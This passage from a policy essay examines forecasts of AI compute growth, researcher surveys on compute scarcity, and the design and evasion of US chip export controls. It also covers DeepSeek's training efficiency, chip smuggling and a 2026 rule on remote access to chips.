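so growth could be far below the old trend and still transform the field. The chips did not run out, either. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Coordination turned out to be manageable too. Megatron-Turing's developers used 4,480 GPUs, and the largest training runs now use tens or hundreds of thousands.

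Lohn and Musser argued that this trend must break and concluded that compute would matter less, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A country still needs to buy chips if growth slows from tenfold to fourfold a year. If anything, compute becomes a bigger advantage when it is expensive, because fewer rivals can afford it. Lohn and Musser did call compute an extremely important factor in AI progress, and their advice on talent would have been sensible anyway, because people are needed to invent better methods and run the machines.

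The parameter race also affected their forecast. They assumed that GPT-4 would have 17.5 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as GPT-3, and used the equations from OpenAI's 2020 scaling work to estimate that training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days. Meta used almost exactly that much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B, which has 43 times fewer parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens of text. The forecast was about right on the size of a future training run but completely wrong about the model it would produce. Under the Chinchilla law, even a model with 10 trillion parameters should be trained with more than 300 times as much compute as Meta used.

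Forecasts continued to disagree. A later CSET paper saw early signs that the growth in compute was slowing and warned of sharply diminishing returns. In its example, increasing the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the share of a model's computer programs that worked from about 65% to 75%. A billion dollars would raise it to only 80%, and a trillion to 90%. However, users had already beaten those figures by finding better ways to use existing models. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, expected much more growth and thought effective compute could reach about a million times that of GPT-4, funded entirely by private companies.

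### What researchers said they lacked

CSET surveyed researchers in June and July 2022 for its *Compute Survey 2022*, and the results came out in April 2023. *Resource Democratization*, a later paper by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, drew on responses to the same survey from more than 500 participants. Participants worried more about shortages of talent and data than about access to compute, and academics and people in industry gave similar answers. The exception was researchers already using a lot of compute, who wanted more.

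The survey also asked what had contributed most to AI progress. For the past ten years, 59% chose compute, but only 40% expected it to matter most over the next ten, with many choosing algorithms instead. *The AI innovation race*, a summary of the results by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, includes CSET's caution that researchers may overrate their profession's importance. It also reports that more than three quarters named a lack of computing power as a reason for revising projects.

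That last figure points to a weakness in asking researchers what holds them back, because they choose projects that fit the machines they have. A professor with eight GPUs doesn't usually plan a model the size of GPT-3, and so wouldn't report being 4,000 GPUs short. The survey may therefore understate how much compute shapes the field. It also took place a few months before ChatGPT came out and made large language models the centre of the industry.

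Musser, who led the survey, argued in The Hill that policy should respond to the whole field, not just to "a few important but anomalous language models". The real disagreement is about what policy should aim for. The average respondent, who needed colleagues and data more than chips, is the right guide if the aim is to help as many researchers as possible, but if it is to lead in the most capable systems, the respondents who matter are the few heavy users, who wanted more compute. The survey is consistent with both views and with the finding by Mertens and colleagues that compute matters most at the frontier.

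People went wrong when they used evidence about research funding to judge chip export controls. In 2023, CSET presented the survey as evidence that compute "isn't the all-purpose lever that many policymakers wish it were", and applied this to both research funding and export controls, which rest partly on scaling laws. The survey is good evidence about research funding, but most respondents used modest amounts of compute, so it is weak evidence about whether a chip shortage would hold back a leading laboratory.

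### Public computing programmes

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was mainly meant for ordinary researchers. Congress had asked for a task force to plan it, and the task force considered computing power, data, educational tools and user support together. In its final report in January 2023, the task force requested $2.6 billion over six years, and a pilot began a year later. Lohn and Musser had advised the task force not to treat compute as the main form of support. They doubted that NAIRR could match the largest research centres, but thought moderately sized models could still produce important results.

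Gelles and colleagues warn that subsidised compute could widen the gap between researchers if those who get it still lack skilled colleagues and data, because well-staffed groups will make the best use of it. That is a reason to fund training and data along with compute, as NAIRR's planners intended, but a weak reason to withhold compute, since the heaviest users did report a shortage.

The European Union's AI gigafactories rest on the opposite view, that a region without very large computing centres cannot build leading models. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five of them, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, and a €20 billion fund to support them. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and training keeps it 40% busy, one gigafactory running for three months could provide

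10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about eight times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and would have made a very large training run in 2024. But at 4.1-fold growth a year, the largest runs grow eightfold in about 18 months and almost 70-fold in three years. A government that fixes the size of a computing centre three years before it opens will probably have a machine well behind the frontier, unless it keeps paying for upgrades. It would also need a team able to train one model on all 100,000 chips, so Lohn and Musser's advice about talent applies even to a programme built on compute.

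The same gigafactory could do a great deal for other research. If 10,000 groups shared it equally, each would have ten chips all year round. Lohn and Musser cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a breakthrough made with modest compute, and say it took a few weeks of training on 16 specialised chips. How useful the gigafactories are will therefore depend a good deal on whether their operators reserve them for a few enormous training runs or share them among thousands of smaller projects.

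## How US chip export controls were designed

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, largely because a small group of officials believed that compute would decide who led in AI. They had to define which chips to restrict, and they changed the definition after a year.

### Computer controls in the 1990s

The United States had tried to limit other countries' computing power before. In the 1990s, exporters needed a licence for any computer above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials worried mainly that countries such as Russia and China would use fast computers to develop nuclear weapons and missiles.

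The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. It was 195 MTOPS in 1992, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, it rose to 7,000 in 1996, 28,000 in 2000 and 190,000 in 2002.

Ordinary computers kept catching up with the export limits. The 2002 limit matched the performance of a popular server containing 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. By 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many home computers would have exceeded the 1996 limit. Foreign companies sold comparable machines, and American manufacturers complained that the controls only cost them sales.

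GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the audit office of Congress, described clusters of linked, readily available computers that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. Government experts and industry representatives agreed that MTOPS was "an outdated and invalid means" of deciding which computers needed a licence. The controls were based on the assumption that a military user needed one very fast machine, but a buyer could get the same computing power from many slower ones. However, officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

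Export controls on high-performance computers may have been workable. The government relaxed them in 1996 based on a Stanford University study that concluded these computers were uncontrollable, but GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for that conclusion.

### Buchanan's case for controlling compute

Ben Buchanan revived the idea for AI in his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2019). He considered which of data, algorithms and compute an export control could affect. Companies already guard their most valuable data, and governments can classify theirs. Researchers post most new algorithms online, and attempts to control exports of computer code had usually failed. Computing power depends on hardware, which is a physical product and so easier to control.

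As evidence that compute mattered, Buchanan cited the growth in training compute that OpenAI had reported. That trend soon ended, but the argument did not depend on it continuing. It relied equally on two claims, that compute was important and that governments could restrict it. Export controls could have done little to restrict data, even if data had mattered just as much.

In 2020, while at CSET, Buchanan took the argument to a wider audience with a Foreign Affairs essay, "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong". It was partly a reply to people who thought China's data would decide the AI race. Buchanan wrote that policymakers were treating compute as a boring commodity when it was "a powerful point of leverage between nations". "The AI Triad", published the same year, gave policymakers the framework behind this view.

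Flynn (2020) accepted the attribution but argued in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, another CSET paper, that the United States should first restrict the equipment used to make chips. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had 94% of the market for that equipment, and some of the machines cost more than $100 million each. Flynn warned that if the United States restricted only chips, China would learn to make its own. This had already happened once, when US controls stopped Intel from supplying a Chinese supercomputer. The builders used Chinese processors instead, and the machine, Sunway TaihuLight, was the world's fastest for two years.

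In 2021 Buchanan joined the White House, where a small group of officials shared these views. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said that the scaling laws paper by Kaplan and colleagues and GPT-3, both from 2020, had convinced them. The paper's error about how to divide compute between model size and data made no difference here, because a chip control works the same way whatever the split. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, gave the group "a lot of rope", and the rules came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT.

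### The 2022 test and the A800

The Commerce Department's export office set out the test in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). An exporter needed a licence to send a chip to China, and would normally be refused one, if the chip met both of these conditions:

- performance score (bits per operation × trillions of operations per second) of 4,800 or more
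- links to other chips that carry 600 gigabytes per second or more

Chips can calculate with long, precise numbers or with short, rough ones, which are faster to process. Multiplying operations per second by the number of bits puts the two on the same scale. A chip reaches a score of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

The second condition makes sense if the danger comes from large training runs. Developers split such a run across thousands of chips, which have to exchange results continually. If the links between them are slow enough, the chips spend much of their time waiting. On this view, a fast chip that communicates slowly is fairly safe to sell.

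The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by selling a chip that failed either one. It cut the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, left its arithmetic speed unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. By early November at least two large Chinese server makers were offering the A800, according to Euronews (2022), and Nvidia said it met the government's "clear test". Nvidia then made the same kind of cut to its newer H100 and called the result the H800. It had a strong reason to make these changes, because the controls had put hundreds of millions of dollars of its revenue at risk, according to Fortune (2023).

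The slower link cost less than the officials had presumably hoped. Suppose that chips in a training run on H100s spend a fifth of the time exchanging results and the rest calculating. The H800's link is 2.25 times slower, so the same run would take

0.8 + (0.2 × 2.25) = 1.25 times as long

A developer can make up for this delay by buying 25% more chips, if the run divides well among them. Engineers can also hide much of the delay by having the chips calculate while data is in transit, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek later did with its H800s.

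### Performance density and the H20

A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the link condition, so a score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to restrict a chip. That change alone brought the A800 and the H800 under the controls.

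The office also limited performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to prevent a version of the clustering problem that had defeated MTOPS. Without this limit, Nvidia might have sold a chip a quarter the size of the H100, with a score of about 3,960. That chip would have been under the old performance limit, and four of them would have done the work of one H100. But its density would be 19.4, the same as the H100's, and the new rule required a licence for any chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

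Exporters to China had to notify the government before shipping chips in a second band below these limits. According to Export Compliance Daily, the band covered chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of 2.9, so it fell just outside both parts of the band. Nvidia kept the H100's large piece of silicon but disabled much of its arithmetic hardware, which lowered both the score and the density.

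| Chip | Performance score | Density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |

The H20 reversed the H800's design by cutting processing speed and restoring the full-speed link, which Nvidia could do because the link condition was gone. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, or 15% of the 1,979 trillion that SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists for the H100. Nvidia also gave it more memory bandwidth than the H100, so the processor can read data from its memory faster. No rule limited memory bandwidth, and the 2022 link condition had expressly excluded traffic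 between a chip and its working memory.

The H20 is a poor chip for training. On the same assumptions as before, a run that takes one month on H100s would take about five and a half months on the same number of H20s. The new rule had therefore achieved its aim, stated in one of its headings, of making sure that chips "for AI training are controlled".

### Why memory bandwidth matters for inference

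Running a language model puts different demands on a chip than training it does. During training, the full text is already available, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together and use each parameter it reads from memory in thousands of calculations. When the model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters again for each token.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters that each occupy one byte, or 70 gigabytes in all, and a single user. The reading speed limits the chip to

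H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

At two FLOP per parameter, 57 tokens take about 8 trillion operations, less than 3% of what the H20 can do in a second. The computing capacity that Nvidia removed would have been idle anyway. Within a month of the 2023 rule, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, a margin close to the H20's advantage in memory bandwidth.

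That comparison overstates the H20's performance in some uses. A chip serving many users at once can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. By the same arithmetic, the H20 reaches its calculating limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295, so the H100 is much better for a busy service with short answers. Memory speed matters more when answers are long, because for every new token the chip also has to read a stored record of the text so far, and each user has a separate record.

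OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model in September 2024. Reasoning models write very long answers, which turned inference from a cost of selling a model into a way of making it more capable. Inference also became a larger part of training, because in reinforcement learning the model has to write many attempts for software to score. A chip that is good at inference can generate those attempts.

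The value of a chip shipment now depended heavily on whether one measured its arithmetic performance or its memory bandwidth. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported in *The H20 Problem* that Chinese companies had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s. That many H20s equal about 194,000 H100s in arithmetic performance and about 1.55 million H100s in memory bandwidth.

### What a better parameter would have changed

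Each version of the controls measured what its drafters thought was scarce. The MTOPS limit measured the speed of a single machine. The 2022 version targeted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast communication, and the 2023 version measured arithmetic alone, regardless of how a buyer assembled the chips. None of them measured the ability to run a model for a long time on a hard problem.

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that, given another chance, the team would have used the 2023 density parameter in 2022. That change would have kept A800s and H800s out of China during the year Nvidia could legally sell them there. It would not have stopped the H20, which Nvidia designed around that parameter, and might only have brought the chip to market a year earlier. To restrict the H20 on technical grounds, the government would have needed a limit on memory bandwidth in finished chips.

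Buchanan's other regret was waiting too long to restrict high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. A December 2024 US rule restricted stacks sold as parts, which made it harder for Chinese companies to build AI chips, but it did not cover the memory inside an H20. The delay also gave buyers time to stockpile, and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, did so before the controls took effect, according to IFP.

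The 2023 parameter was harder to criticise at the time, when larger training runs were producing most of the progress and nobody had released a reasoning model. But the export office had written about the "development and deployment" of military AI, and deployment means inference. That alone would have justified a limit on memory bandwidth, although the limit might also have covered more chips with ordinary commercial uses.

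### Whether compute was the right target

The broader belief that compute matters has held up better than any of the parameters. Buchanan said that the importance of compute "feels validated", though he helped design the policy and now advises Anthropic and other companies. More independent support comes from Mertens and colleagues, who found that the best models owe most of their performance to compute. Reasoning models moved some of the useful compute from training to inference, which made the H20 more valuable and the parameter less suitable. They have not weakened the broader belief, because a developer with more chips still has an advantage in both training and inference.

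Buchanan did not claim that the advantage would be permanent. In the ChinaTalk interview, the best defence of the policy was that "it buys us time", which helps only if the United States uses it. A temporary advantage fits the estimates of how quickly better methods make up for a shortage of compute.

The claim that governments can control compute has a more mixed record. Conditions were better than in the 1990s, when many companies made computers fast enough to matter. Officials were also willing to keep the limit fixed. In the 1990s they had raised it to follow the market, but in 2023 they kept the threshold score at 4,800 even though Nvidia's best chip had already passed 15,000.

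Chipmaking equipment was the weak point, as Flynn had feared. The 2022 rule restricted equipment as well as chips, but the Foundation for American Innovation argues that large gaps in the equipment controls have "meaningfully enabled" China's progress. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, said that equipment exports to China had doubled after the controls began. Buchanan agreed that the US could have been more aggressive by applying its law to foreign-made equipment instead of negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments. But he had told the Senate in 2019 that controls had to be multilateral to work, and forcing allies to comply would have risked their cooperation.

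By late 2023 several large Chinese companies were buying Huawei's Ascend 910B, which Patel and colleagues placed between the A100 and the H100 in performance. China was therefore replacing American chips, as Flynn had predicted, but not in large numbers. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that the AI chips China made in 2025 would have only 1 to 4% of the total computing power of those made by the United States. Smuggling was another gap in the controls, because limiting each chip's performance does not prevent it.

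### Weapons, surveillance and other aims

The officials also gave reasons that did not depend on any theory of AI progress. In 2022 the export office wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, plan military operations, and monitor its citizens. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", referring to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. Restricting these uses could still have been worthwhile even if attributing AI progress to compute had turned out to be wrong.

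More compute helps with weapons modelling but is not enough by itself. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and that simulating a nuclear explosion takes data and software from real tests. China has tested nuclear weapons, so it has that data, and faster computers could reduce its need for new tests.

But the 2022 performance score was not well suited to restricting weapons modelling. Weapons simulations have traditionally needed precise 64-bit arithmetic, and when the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control pact, replaced MTOPS in 2005, they chose a measure that counts only calculations of at least that precision. A chip would have to perform 75 trillion 64-bit operations per second to reach the 2022 limit of 4,800. The H100 manages about 67 trillion, and exceeded the limit only because it is much faster with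 the shorter numbers that AI uses. A separate part of the 2022 rule, which restricted items bound for Chinese supercomputers, was a better fit for weapons modelling.

For the same reason, the H20 was much less of a loophole for weapons work than for AI. It performs only about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Surveillance and military planning, however, mostly use finished models, so a test designed around training never fit them closely.

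These other aims gave the controls a second justification but probably did not cause them. Worries about nuclear modelling were decades old, and limits under the MTOPS system had kept loosening despite them. By Buchanan's account, the new factor in 2021 was a group of officials convinced that compute drove AI. Without that conviction, the United States might still have restricted Chinese supercomputers and military laboratories, as it had since 2015, but it probably would have let Nvidia keep selling its best chips to other buyers in China.

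## What DeepSeek's efficiency did and did not show

In January 2025, many people concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made US chip controls pointless. It had released a language model, DeepSeek-V3, in December, and on 20 January it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Both came close to the best American models, and DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at under $6 million. On 27 January the NASDAQ share index fell more than 3%, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17%. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Those who thought the controls were pointless reasoned that if a small team could nearly match companies spending billions, better algorithms might matter more than chips, and Washington might have restricted the wrong thing.

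### What the $5.6 million covered

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) itemises the cost of training V3. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had redesigned to pass the 2022 export test, for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated that this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the cost of training the R1-series model whose answers V3 learned from late in its training.

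The missing costs were probably much larger than the reported one. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. If the reports are right and all those chips were as fast as H800s, DeepSeek had enough computing power to repeat V3's final training run every two or three days.

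The amount of training compute is easier to check. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The 6ND rule counts only these active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026) explains, so for 14.8 trillion tokens it gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, is the best comparison because Meta published the model's training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The chip-hours for Llama come from *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey that has since been updated.

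| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | about 15 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours | 2.8 million (H800) | 30.8 million (H100) |
| FLOP per chip-hour | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

V3 beat the other open models in DeepSeek's own tests and used less than a tenth of Llama's training compute. In a like-for-like comparison at $2 per GPU-hour, training would have cost about $62 million for Llama and $6 million for V3. The "billions" in the news coverage were American companies' total spending, including chips for later models and for serving customers.

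### How DeepSeek saved compute

Nearly all of the saving is in the first row of the table. Llama is a dense model, so it uses every parameter for every token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks the eight best suited to each token.

Mixture-of-experts models are awkward to train because the router tends to favour a few experts and leave the rest idle. The usual remedy is to penalise the model for uneven use, which also makes it somewhat worse at its main task. DeepSeek instead had the training software adjust each expert's score after every step, lowering it slightly if the expert was overloaded and raising it slightly if it was underused. The adjustment affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their output gets.

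Splitting a model into experts also forces chips to exchange a lot of data, since a token's experts may be on different servers. DeepSeek found that its chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as calculating. Its engineers wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that runs two streams of work at once, so that the chips calculate for one stream while sending data for the other. They also limited each token to experts on at most four servers.

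Two other methods saved time or memory. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips can in theory process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Rounding errors build up when a chip adds thousands of such numbers, so the software moved the running totals into a more precise format after every 128 additions. In test runs, this kept the loss within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. DeepSeek also compressed the record of earlier text that a model keeps in memory as it writes, which mostly makes the finished model cheaper to run.

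Thanks to these methods, DeepSeek got as much useful arithmetic out of each H800 as Meta got out of each H100. It needed 8-bit numbers to do so, while Meta used 16-bit ones, so the slower links and the scattered experts probably still reduced DeepSeek's efficiency.

Most of the ideas behind DeepSeek's efficiency were not new. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the mixture-of-experts design in transformers to Google's GShard in 2020 and notes that DeepSeek published its own version in January 2024. DeepSeek pushed the design further than others had and made it work on a large scale.

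R1 cost even less to train. DeepSeek took V3's pretrained version and used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports two runs on 512 H800s, lasting about 198 and 80 hours, plus 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $295,000 at the same rental price. Amodei argued that any company with a good pretrained model could have made similar gains at the time, because nobody had yet spent much on this kind of training. He expected the cheap gains to run out as everyone scaled it up.

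### Two readings of the result

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the market fell, argued against the controls. It said that American companies had so much compute that they had little reason to use it carefully, while Chinese engineers had less and so found better methods. The controls therefore "may actually be accelerating" China's progress. Once China could also make its own advanced chips, it would have both those chips and the better methods.

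Amodei and two analysts at RAND, an American research institute, thought DeepSeek's result was roughly what anyone should have expected. The analysts, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, wrote in *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months since 2012. Amodei put the current gain at about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models of a year earlier, by roughly as much as a model would be if it were trained with half the compute. Given both the fourfold gain and the twofold shortfall, it would be normal for V3 to cost one-eighth as much to train as those models. He described V3 as close to American models that were seven to ten months older.

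The claim that V3 was on trend is weaker than it sounds. V3 used almost twelve times less compute than Llama, released five months earlier, and at the rate Lin and Heim give, that reduction should have taken more than two years. Amodei's version of the claim holds because he compares V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose cost he gave only as a few tens of millions of dollars. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain also differ so much that an eightfold saving could represent anywhere from 14 months to more than four years of progress. Meta's choice of a dense design, when a more efficient one was already public, better explains the gap with Llama. This makes V3 look like a very good use of known methods, and less of a break with the past than the comparison with Llama suggests.

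The stronger argument is that DeepSeek still used American chips. It bought H800s during the year Nvidia could legally sell them, and according to RAND it also had a cluster of 10,000 A100s from before the export controls. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, named "the embargo on high-end chips" as the company's main constraint.

Lin and Heim add that a better rule in 2022 would have left DeepSeek with H20s, which are 6.7 times slower at arithmetic than H100s. That would have hindered the company but hardly stopped V3, because about 13,700 H20s could have trained the model in the same two months. Chinese companies later ordered 1.3 million H20s. No realistic chip control could have prevented a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Controls can affect whether a company can carry out runs a hundred times larger, and how many experiments it can try first.

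Brookings was right that DeepSeek's methods got more out of each chip. But DeepSeek published those methods, so anyone with chips could use them, including American companies with several times as many. Better methods reduce the advantage of having more compute only if the side with less compute keeps them to itself, or if extra compute stops being useful.

Both sides had interests. Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek and had been lobbying for stricter controls, while Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft give money to Brookings.

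### Export policy after January 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell H20s to China, which amounted to a ban. Lin and Heim had urged such a restriction in February, because reasoning models had made chips with fast memory more valuable. In July the administration reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

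In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, in return for 25% of the revenue. Beijing reportedly discouraged state-linked companies from buying it (The Cipher Brief). Two months later, Deccan Herald reported that the shipments were still waiting on conditions attached to the approvals. Sales of the whole H100 generation to China had halted by the end of November 2026, according to Chinese analysts quoted in the state-owned Global Times (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

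The main argument for the looser policy was that it would keep China dependent on American chips, not that DeepSeek had made chips unimportant. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others wanted that dependence, and thought a ban would only push China to make its own chips. Someone who believed that compute decided everything could agree with them, and would have even more reason to want China dependent.

Officials paid less attention to rented chips. A Chinese developer could use American chips without importing them by renting them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but the new administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The gap remained until November 2026, when the Commerce Department's export office, BIS (2026), issued a rule on remote access that the Treasury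 and the National Security Council had written.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how the rule works. An exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre, or a group of linked ones, that it knows will provide compute above a total performance score of 12 million to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The score uses the same scale as the chip controls. Data centres already above that limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

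The limit equals about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). With 750 H100s, a developer could repeat V3's training in about five months, but repeating Llama 3.1 405B's would take nearly five years. So the rule allows a developer to train one efficient model on the scale of late 2024, but very little above that scale. Chinese customers of the same data centre would have to share this allowance.

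### Restricted chips and borrowed answers

Evidence has since grown that Chinese developers had more American compute than the rules allowed. In December 2025 The Information, citing unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the report said smugglers had installed the chips in data centres in countries where they were legal, let the equipment makers inspect them, then taken them apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia called the story farfetched. In February 2026 an unnamed senior American official repeated the main claim and said the chips were in Inner Mongolia, but would not explain how the government knew, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*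 (2026).

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has a much larger estimate. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 to a million chips.

The public evidence is trade data. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. Most of that gap could be innocent, because China classifies imports by where they were made, while Taiwan classifies exports only by where they were first sent, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell. The prices are stronger evidence, because units arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues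 trace at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. The 1.5-gigawatt figure also depends on private data that the firm sells, so outsiders can't check it.

If the estimate is even half right, both readings from January 2025 need correcting. Chinese developers were not relying on clever methods alone. Amodei thought that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically hard to move. That now looks too optimistic about enforcement.

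Some of the apparent efficiency may also have come from American models. The official who spoke to Reuters believed that DeepSeek's new model had probably relied on distillation from leading American models, whose training compute would not be counted in DeepSeek's total. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, more recently began distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access. It is unclear how much such copying improves a model. Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled American models.

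### What happened when access tightened

In November 2026 Chinese companies hurried to rent Nvidia chips abroad before any new restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Reports of delays followed soon after the rule came out. Z.ai moved its target for releasing GLM-5.5 from November to the end of the year, and the release could slip into 2027. If Moonshot lost all its overseas compute, the time between its main models could grow from six months to a year or more. According to KIberblick, insiders also told The Information that Nvidia chips outside China had been decisive for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Tencent delayed its next model too, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

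These delays suggest that compute still matters a great deal to companies that supposedly no longer needed it. But they are weak evidence about the rule's impact, because a model due in November was already late, or nearly so, when the rule took effect on the 19th, and existing data centres still had three months to apply for licences. Nvidia's halted shipments and the loss of access for distillation are at least as likely to have caused the delays. Developers also find it convenient to blame Washington for ordinary delays.

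The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they trail the best public American models by some months. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that tighter controls may put Chinese models up to nine months behind. That would be about how far behind Amodei placed V3 in January 2025, so the gap has not changed much in almost two years.

Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, has estimated how much more compute the United States could have than Chinese companies. In December 2026, its *Recursive Self-Denial* compared two policies. Under a bargaining approach, Chinese companies rent compute from the big American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, the US government blocks remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

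| US policy | American lead in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict enforcement | 12× | 17× | 5× |

The authors, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, think a muddled path between the two is most likely.

They estimate that the American lead in compute would be about sixfold in 2027 without strict enforcement. If better methods were the only way to make up that shortage, catching up would take one to four years at the published rates of algorithmic progress. Yet Chinese models are less than a year behind. Distillation and uncounted chips could explain part of this. American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers rather than to improve their next model, which could explain more of it. A country's total compute is therefore a poor guide to how much goes into its best model.

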